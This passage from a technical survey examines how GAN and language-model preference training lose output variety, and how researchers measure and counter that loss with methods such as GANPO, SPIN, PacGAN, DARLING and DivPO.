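Juneja and colleagues also present a proof that the regularized game converges to a unique equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player chooses probabilities directly, and they don't claim that training the network weights will find the equilibrium. They argue that convergence only requires a penalty that makes each player's objective curve downwards in its own choices. That holds in a zero-sum game, where the players' effects on each other cancel, but the rewards in this game don't sum to zero. As a counterexample, suppose one player adjusts x to increase 2xy − x²/2 and the other adjusts y to increase 2xy − y²/2, both by gradient ascent. Each objective curves downwards in the player's own variable, yet x + y grows exponentially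 from almost any starting point. The measured benefit of optimistic updates is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### A discriminator for hidden states

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GANPO, which keeps the loss of DPO or a similar method unchanged and adds discriminators that discourage the policy from moving away from the reference model. Two sentences can mean nearly the same thing and share no words, so a penalty on token probabilities may be a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. GANPO runs both models on the same preferred and dispreferred answers from the dataset. One discriminator compares their final hidden states on preferred answers, and another does so on dispreferred answers. The policy is trained to minimize its usual preference loss while making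 its hidden states indistinguishable from the reference model's.

This game has three stabilizers. The discriminators' learning rate is half the policy's. Spectral normalization, which BigGAN also used, divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which limits how sharply the score can change. With a relativistic loss, the discriminators estimate whether a hidden state looks more like the reference model's than the average policy state does, instead of scoring it alone. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

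| Model and method | Without discriminators | With discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama3-8B, SimPO | 48.3% | 50.5% |

All four changes are small improvements. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The advantage over DPO was clearer at high sampling temperatures, where the DPO model's ability to follow formatting instructions fell more steeply. Training took about 4% longer with DPO on the smaller model and 50% longer with SimPO.

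Jiang and colleagues describe the discriminators as a constraint against mode collapse, but they did not measure the variety of the policy's answers. The discriminators receive only hidden states for answers in the dataset, not text that the policy writes. If the policy stopped producing some kind of answer, they could detect the loss only if it also changed how the model represents the dataset's answers.

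### A GAN discriminator without the game

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN discriminator and a GAN penalty to tune an image generator, but does not train the discriminator and generator simultaneously. The discriminator first learns to separate real images from those of a pretrained generator. It then stays frozen while reinforcement learning tunes the generator on the discriminator's raw score.

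The RLHF target explains why a frozen judge can work here. An optimal raw score is r = log(p_data/p_ref), where p_ref is the pretrained generator's distribution. At β = 1 the target is then

p_ref · exp(r) = p_ref · p_data/p_ref = p_data

which is the distribution of real images, with all its variety. In practice the discriminator sees each image only through the features of a pretrained vision network, so training can correct only the differences that those features capture.

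With this method, the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, a standard measure on which lower is better, dropped from 9.38 to 2.62 for one generator. The best results came from β between 0.1 and 0.2, although the theoretical value is 1. Smaller values were dangerous because lowering β sharply increases the weight of images the generator produces too rarely. If a kind of image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, its weight is multiplied by 3 at β = 1 but by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. Coverage of the real images fell at β = 0.05, and the generator collapsed at 0.025.

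The R1 penalty helped at these stronger settings. At β = 0.1, the generator collapsed without it, but with a small penalty it produced better images than at β = 1 with no penalty. At β = 1, the penalty made results worse. Beltran-Velez and colleagues conclude that the penalty plays a different role here than in ordinary GANs. There is no circling to damp, and by flattening the discriminator's score, the penalty probably just offsets the stronger emphasis on reward. A discriminator's accuracy did not reliably indicate its value as a reward. One that learned from raw images without pretrained features reached 95% accuracy but gave the worst results of the designs they compared.

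### Self-play and the last iterate

A policy can also act as its own opponent. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which works this way. In every round, the current model writes answers to prompts that already have human answers. The next model trains with the DPO loss, using the human answer as preferred, the current model's answer as dispreferred, and the current model as the reference.

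The DPO loss makes the policy its own discriminator. Its best implicit reward is the log-ratio of human to model probabilities, so a round trained to its optimum gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · (p_human(y)/π_old(y))^(1/β)

If the model already matches the human answers, it stays there. Chen and colleagues proved that this is the only resting point, which isn't the same as proving that training reaches it. The formula multiplies the log-ratio between model and human odds by 1 − 1/β in each round. The gap therefore shrinks only when β is above ½. Suppose people give answer A 60% of the time and the model starts at 80%:

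| β | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | nearly 100% |

At β = 0.5 the model alternates endlessly between two answers to the same question, and at β = 0.1 the swings keep growing. In practice, each training round stops well before the optimum, which limits the overshoot. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in the early rounds and raised it to 5 in the last, when the model's outputs were close to the human data. Their model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains in each successive round.

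Nash learning, in which a policy seeks answers that raters would prefer to any opponent's, can circle for a different reason. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy that favours A gives its opponent a reason to favour C, which then gives the policy a reason to favour B. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, but plain self-play with small steps circles it, as in the xy game. The average of the policies over training does converge to the equilibrium, but it is awkward to use because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their answers, and keeping every checkpoint to sample from takes a lot of storage. This cycle can't occur under the Bradley–Terry model, because its hidden scores put all the answers in one order.

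Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, add a KL penalty to the game and let the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that, for a policy that can adjust every probability directly, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which leans towards the reference model's preferences. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) approaches the equilibrium of the original game by periodically moving the reference model towards the current policy.

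The penalty damps the cycle as friction did in the one-parameter GAN, and the strength of the damping again depends on β. Suppose raters are unanimous on each pair of the three answers above, and the reference model gives every answer equally often. If the policy follows its natural gradient in small steps near the equilibrium, one lap takes about 22 units of time and multiplies the policy's distance from equilibrium by e^(−22β). That distance falls by 89% per lap at β = 0.1 but by only about 2% at β = 0.001, where a run of realistic length could still end almost anywhere on the circle.

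## How lost variety is measured

Blur and distortion are easy to see in a sample of generated images, but missing kinds of image are not. A generator that never produces a face with glasses can still produce faces that all look perfect. GAN researchers therefore developed tests for missing outputs. Researchers who study preference fine-tuning need similar tests, and they also have to decide when two texts count as the same answer. Much of the disagreement about how much variety tuning removes, and at which stage, comes from deciding this differently.

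### Counting modes

The most direct test uses data whose modes are known in advance. Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on one such dataset, Stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 equally common three-digit combinations, with each digit in its own colour channel. A classifier identifies the combination in each generated image. In 25,600 samples, a generator that matched the data would produce each combination about 26 times and would have less than a one in 100 million chance of missing even one, so any missing combination indicates a real loss of variety.

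The count is a poor measure of proportions, though. A combination that the generator makes at a tenth of the proper rate still has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, which is enough for it to count in full. Most datasets also have no list of modes to count; nobody can list every kind of face, for example.

### The birthday test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) presents a way to estimate variety without such a list. Earlier theory had given reason for concern by showing that a generator can almost completely fool a discriminator of limited size while making only a limited number of different images. The number needed grows only slightly faster than the discriminator's size. A GAN could therefore come close to its training optimum with most of the real variety missing.

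Their test relies on the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. The researchers generate a batch of s images, use software to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check by eye whether any pair is a duplicate. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repeat in the batch is about

1 − exp(−s²/2N)

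This equals one half when N = s²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 s². Arora and Zhang use the rougher estimate N ≈ s².

When a standard GAN generated celebrity faces, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size suggests that the GAN could produce about 160,000 different faces, and the birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000. The training set had over 200,000 images. A GAN that also learned to map images back to noise needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests up to a million faces. These estimates are rough because doubling the batch size quadruples them. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), which summarizes a later version of the study, gives 640,000 instead of the original 160,000.

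The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorized their data. Variety also grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, as the theory suggested it might. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicate cars or frogs appeared in batches of 50, while duplicate birds and ships took batches of 500. By the formula, these batch sizes correspond to about 1,800 and 180,000 distinct images, compared with the 6,000 photographs of each kind in CIFAR-10.

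The same calculation works for text. Suppose a developer repeatedly samples batches of 20 answers to one prompt and finds a repeated answer in half of the batches. The formula gives N = 400/(2 log 2), so the model behaves as if it had about 290 equally likely answers. (An exact calculation gives about 280, and the s² rule gives 400.) The developer can estimate this without seeing nearly that many different answers.

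However, real answers are not equally likely. A model that gave one answer 8% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would also produce a repeat in about half of its batches. Arora and Zhang accept this because they count such concentration as itself a failure. Recognizing a repeat is the harder problem with text, since long answers almost never match word for word.

### What a single score conceals

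For images, the most common single score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Software passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier, records the features it computes, and compares the mean and spread of the two sets. With only one feature, the formula would be

FID = (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The two-humped target used earlier to compare the directions of KL has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The wide Gaussian has the same mean and standard deviation, so its distance is zero, even though it fills the gap between the humps. The narrow Gaussian, which misses one hump entirely, scores 13.7. A generator that produced both humps but shifted them 3.7 to the right would also score 13.7. FID can't tell a developer whether outputs are missing or wrong.

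GAN researchers began to report both precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in regions of feature space where real images lie, and recall is the share of real images that fall in regions the generator covers. If half of the real images show dogs, and a generator reproduces that half perfectly but makes nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Recall has the same weakness as mode counting, because a region can count as covered even if the generator rarely produces images there.

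Precision is easy to define for a language model as the share of its answers that are good. Recall is much harder, because measuring it requires a collection of all the good answers the model should give, and few prompts have one. Most studies of language models instead measure how much a model's answers differ from each other, but that number can fall either because good answers have disappeared or because bad ones have.

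### Within a prompt and across prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled study. It compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarize Reddit posts, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after further training with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One measure of variety counted distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. Another averaged the distances between vectors representing the summaries' meanings. A third used a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it.

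They applied each measure both within prompts, by comparing the 16 summaries of one post, and across prompts, by comparing one summary of each post. A model that always summarized a given post in the same way would have no variety within prompts but could have plenty across them. A model that used one style for every post would lose variety across prompts as well.

RLHF greatly reduced variety among outputs for the same prompt, in both wording and meaning, but reduced variety across prompts much less. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not reduce variety across prompts in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss across prompts under RLHF. Contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully between the models, either within or across prompts.

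Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowered both performance and variety within prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the RLHF target, which approaches the supervised model as β grows, because the supervised model was more varied. The formula describes fully optimized policies, so these runs may not have reached their targets.

Kirk and colleagues also tried their measures on models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures, which work best on short texts, had failed to detect differences between the models.

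### Which stage removes the variety

Since Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, they could not see what supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the pretrained model. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to RLVR. This table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

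| Models | Supervised | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both of the first two lines, as it did in the Tulu 3 checkpoints examined in the work on verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to training data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. The two results aren't fully independent, because Instruct training began from the Think model after its supervised stage, so the −38 reflects a partial recovery from −62.

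DPO removed 11% of the remaining variety in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line. It seems almost harmless in the Think line, but there was less variety left there to remove. A study that tested only one of these lines could find DPO either almost harmless or harmful, depending on the line.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping the earlier stages, because the RL-Zero models had changed much less, and a model that has learned little will naturally keep most of its old variety. On grade-school mathematics, they answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty may help, but the RLVR stage had no KL penalty in the other two lines either.

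Sampling settings affect these figures too. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 10 to 1, whereas Kirk and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Making the Think models answer at once, without reasoning first, sharply lowered their accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore variety. The loss of variety therefore came from what the models had learned rather than from the format of their answers.

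### Wording, meaning and usable answers

The choice of measure can reverse the direction of the effect. On story prompts, variety of wording in Olmo's Think model rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model wrote similar stories in varied language. Kirk and colleagues had seen variety of wording fall, but their comparison began with a supervised model. Pretrained models often repeat phrases within a long text, especially at low temperatures, which may explain why Olmo's variety of wording started so low.

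Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters only among outputs good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying a program's input but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs for every test input.

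Suppose a pretrained model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The pretrained model produces 4 valid programs, all different, and the tuned model produces 24 valid programs of 8 different kinds. The pretrained model's valid programs are more varied, but the tuned model produces twice as many different programs that work. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from supervised ones, but the preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that the overall variety of usable output rose.

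For stories, they multiplied the dissimilarity of each pair by the quality of both stories, using a language model as the judge. The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from supervised ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety among usable outputs | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
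| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

Preference fine-tuning appears to greatly reduce variety of content if quality is ignored, but to do the opposite if only usable outputs are counted. However, the usable-output score for stories heavily favors quality because it counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair. If both stories improve by 25%, the score stays the same even when their dissimilarity falls by 36%. The pairwise version of the score for programs counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model can raise its score by failing some of the time.

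Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from the model giving fewer wrong answers by comparing variety among all answers with variety among correct ones. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and below 10% on another, where nearly all of the apparent collapse consisted of mistakes the model had stopped making.

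### Distinct answers and a human baseline

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names is therefore a repeat. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled themselves, then used it to count the distinct answers among ten samples for each of 1,100 prompts. The paper gives the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

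They also computed a utility score out of 10, which gives no credit for repeats and less weight to later answers. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2. These are five of the 20 models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
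| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

GPT-4o's score of 2.88 is roughly what a model with three equally likely answers would get. Small models gave more distinct answers, though the low utility of Llama 3.2 1B suggests that many of those answers were poor.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than eight samples from each leading model. When the models could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the human group. The comparison is between eight people and one model, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a single person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same one every time. All of the models had already been tuned, so the results show how little variety they had, but not how much preference fine-tuning had removed.

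Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that different models also give similar answers. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended prompts, and compared them by embedding similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning that is 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same prompt from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different prompts.

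Comparison with those random pairs exaggerates the result, because two answers to the same prompt share a subject, vocabulary and format even if their ideas have nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt, with 20% to 32% of such pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some of the repetition is real. The current version of their paper describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

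The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers from the original project and label the comparisons. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, and many other comparisons also appeared rarely. That disproves the two clusters, but the answers still varied little, since most of them used the same comparison. Nobody knows how often people would choose a river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but abandoned the data because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

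In tests of different prompts, two measures of variety diverged widely on the same answers. Asking the model to be a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled the number of directions in which the answers' embeddings spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

### Rare answers and lost abilities

All of these tests sample a model's ordinary answers, so they can't distinguish an answer the model rarely gives from one it can no longer give. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for each separately. They used questions about everyday decisions where cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism, and trained models to favour one side. At intervals during training, they checked which side a model chose when given no guidance, and whether it could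 answer from either side when explicitly instructed to.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and they got worse at arguing from the other side as training continued. RLHF and DPO had both effects too, and weaker KL penalties made the second effect larger. The models failed mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched the other side's values, not because they were unwilling to follow the instruction to argue from that side. A little training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default choice mostly unchanged.

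The success of verbalized sampling suggested that the answers missing from a tuned model's output had only become rare. Dierking and colleagues show that further training can make them hard to elicit. They deliberately used an extreme case in which every training example favoured the same side, so their result is stronger evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

### Success within k tries

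For problems with checkable answers, researchers often measure coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. At 0.1%, pass@256 is 23%. With a large k, pass@k therefore resembles mode counting, because it mainly reflects which problems the model can solve at all and increases very little when the model solves them more reliably.

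RLVR can improve reliability while reducing coverage. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training changes these rates to 51% and 0%, the average single-attempt success rate stays at 25.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

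Such declines don't show that RLVR teaches a model nothing its pretrained version couldn't already do, though according to Chen and colleagues, other researchers have interpreted them that way. The total number of solvable problems can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones, if it loses the ability to solve more. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, though more were lost. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

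Chen and colleagues' experiment with restricted training is stronger evidence. RLVR usually samples about eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100% already. Further training on it can't expand coverage but still concentrates the policy. When they trained only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's level. These problems offer no correct answers to reinforce, so training on them can only make the sampled mistakes less likely.

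Pass@k has two weaknesses as a measure of variety. It can reward guessing. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guesses reach a pass@256 of 23%. It also ignores variety among correct solutions, so a model that repeats one correct method every time gets a perfect score. On the grade-school problems that Karouzos and colleagues used, every Olmo model had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%, even though the tuned models' answers had become nearly identical in meaning.

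Whether the loss of variety matters there depends on how developers use the samples. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception.

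### Image generators

Lost variety is easier to see in tuned image generators. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe generators that drift towards one high-scoring look, such as glossy, overexposed pictures with similar faces. They call this preference mode collapse and attribute it to biases in the reward model. In one example, given a prompt for minimalism, the generator returned an oily, over-rendered image that people rated poorly but the reward model scored highly. By the definitions used here, this is both over-optimization and lost variety, because the reward model scores a style too highly and the policy applies it to everything.

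DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four categories, which are people's identity, artistic style, layout, and lighting and colour. Each prompt specifies the feature to show, and separate measures track how widely the images vary in each category. The reinforcement learning methods compared on the benchmark tended to gain reward at the expense of this variety. The method introduced with the benchmark, which corrects for bias in the reward, kept more of it.

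DivGenBench measures variety across prompts, in Kirk and colleagues' sense. A generator could do well on it by following every instruction and still draw the same picture every time it gets the same prompt. In language models, Kirk and colleagues found a larger loss of variety within prompts than across them.

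## Scoring outputs in groups

Repetition is a property of a set of outputs, but most training signals score one output at a time. An ordinary GAN discriminator can still learn, over many updates, that an image has become too common, but a frozen reward model can't. Researchers in both fields have therefore tried scoring outputs in groups. In GANs, the real data show how varied a group should be. Preference fine-tuning usually has no such reference, so developers have to define variety themselves, and some policies have met the definition without producing anything useful.

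### Minibatch discrimination

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains how scoring images separately leads to collapse. Shortly before a collapse, the gradients for many similar images all point towards the image that the discriminator currently finds most realistic, and nothing pushes the images apart. After the collapse, the discriminator learns to reject that image. But identical images receive identical gradients, so they move together towards whichever image the discriminator now finds most realistic.

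Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, tells the discriminator how close each image is to the rest of its batch. The network computes several short lists of features for every image. For each list, it measures the distance between images i and j and converts it to a closeness score:

c(i, j) = exp(−distance)

The closeness of two images is 1 if they are identical and almost 0 if they are very different. The network adds up each image's closeness to the others in the batch and passes the totals to the discriminator's next layer. In a batch of 64 copies of one image, every total would be 63. The discriminator still classifies each image individually, but it also receives these totals for batches of real images, so it can learn how similar real images usually are.

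People could tell this GAN's handwritten digits from real ones in only 52.4% of 2,000 judgements, when guessing would give 50%. That test measured how realistic the digits looked, not how varied they were. The group-scoring method failed completely when Salimans and colleagues used a GAN to help train a classifier from a few labelled images. A later image generator, Progressive GAN, used a simpler version based on the standard deviation of features across the batch, according to *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017).

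### Packing samples together

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) makes a smaller change. Its discriminator receives a pack of m images, either all real or all generated, and classifies the pack as a whole. Only the discriminator's input layer grows, and the generator and the loss stay the same.

A toy example shows why this discourages missing modes. Suppose the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generator A produces nothing below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest. Generator B covers the whole range but produces numbers below 0.5 only 30% of the time, instead of 50%. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Both generators are at a distance of 0.2 from the data, so a discriminator that receives one number at a time can reach at most 60% accuracy against either.

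With two numbers at a time, the chance that at least one real number falls below 0.2 is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Generator A never produces such a pair, so its distance from the data rises to 0.36. Generator B's rises only to 0.24, and the gap widens with larger packs:

| Numbers in a pack | Distance of generator A | Distance of generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
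| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Packing therefore penalizes a missing region more than a moderate imbalance. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal discriminator with a right-or-wrong loss. The same reasoning applies to a generator that makes many images of a kind that is rare in the data.

An ideal discriminator learns no more from a pack of images than from the same images scored separately. The images are independent, so the log-odds that the pack is real are the sum of the log-odds for each image. *ComGAN* (2023) also derives this relation for one version of PacGAN. Packing does change how heavily the loss penalizes each kind of error. It probably also helps real discriminators, which are far from ideal, because two near-identical images are easy to detect side by side.

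Lin and colleagues counted modes on Stacked MNIST, the test with 1,000 three-digit combinations. These are the average numbers of combinations that each method produced:

| Method | Standard networks | Small discriminator, half the generator's size | Small discriminator, a quarter of the generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 79 | 488 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 837 | 264 |
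| Unrolling, 10 steps | – | 817 | 327 |
| Packs of two | 1,000 | 841 | 485 |
| Packs of four | 1,000 | 820 | 667 |

With standard networks, GANs trained with packs of two produced every combination in all ten runs. Minibatch discrimination did worse than the ordinary GAN in this test, perhaps because it raised the number of weights in the discriminator from 4 million to 48 million. With small discriminators, no method produced every combination. The comparison with unrolling is uneven, since Lin and colleagues copied the unrolling figures from Metz and colleagues and trained their own GANs five times as long. Their ordinary GAN is the fairer baseline, and packing beat it in every column.

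They also applied the birthday test to batches of 1,024 generated faces. Across four discriminator sizes, 42% to 100% of the ordinary GAN's batches contained near-duplicates, compared with 0% to 33% when using packs of two.

### Rewarding differences in meaning

GRPO already compares several answers to each prompt, but only to find which ones scored above average. Neither IPS-GRPO nor MARA can detect when two differently worded jokes use the same pun. IPS-GRPO divides each reward by how often its outcome appears, so it needs outcomes that software can count, and MARA treats every wording as a separate answer.

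Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses the classifier to compare each pair. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this share by the score from an ordinary reward model, and reinforcement learning uses the product as the reward.

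Suppose five of eight jokes use the same pun and the other three are different from those and from each other. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven, so its diversity is 0.43, while each of the other three has a diversity of 1. If the reward model scores all eight jokes equally, each unusual joke now gets more than twice the reward of a joke with the repeated pun.

This rule handles mediocre answers better than dividing by frequency does. If an idea has quality q and makes up a share p of the policy's answers, its average reward is q(1 − p). With no KL penalty, training settles when every idea still in use has the same average reward. In the earlier example of one answer with a reward of 1 and a hundred with 0.1, a policy trained by dividing by frequency gave the best answer only 9% of the time. With DARLING's rule, it would give that answer about 90% of the time, because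 diversity can't exceed 1 and so can't raise a mediocre answer's reward above 0.1.

Multiplying scores by diversity works only if the scores are positive. If a bad answer scores −2, a diversity of 0.43 raises its reward to −0.86, which would encourage the model to repeat it. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer has to choose a scale that keeps them positive.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users. They measured quality by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and variety by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench:

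| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without reward scaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The third row is the fairest baseline because, like DARLING, it leaves out GRPO's usual division by the spread of the rewards. That division magnifies tiny differences between answers. With it restored, DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, giving 4.26 distinct answers after DARLING and 2.31 after GRPO.

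The variety results aren't fully independent of the training, because DARLING's classifier learned from NoveltyBench's human labels. The classifier agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs. On difficult mathematics and coding prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to judge whether two solutions use different strategies. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had received no preference fine-tuning, DARLING reached an average single-attempt accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO. Multiplying quality by diversity is safest in this setting because a wrong answer earns zero however unusual it is.

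### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss but changes the pairs. Developers who build DPO pairs from a model's own answers often score a pool of answers and pair the best with the worst. DivPO uses a threshold, ρ, to pick out good and bad answers from the pool. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are bad. DivPO then pairs the rarest good answer, as the preferred one, with the most common bad answer. An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses uncommon words, or if another language model picks it as the most unusual.

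In the simplest task, models had to give a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. The average over the three attributes was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO on freshly sampled answers and 54.1% after DivPO. Almost all answers from both trained models had the correct format. Every valid answer received the same reward, so this task tested DivPO in a case where varying the valid answers did not lower the reward.

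In a second task, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO used 74.6% more unique words than DPO and scored 6.4% lower on a reward model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen DPO answers contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's answers contained 58 different words, including "perspicacious", "aesthete" and "ennui". Word counts can't show whether these words would lead to different stories.

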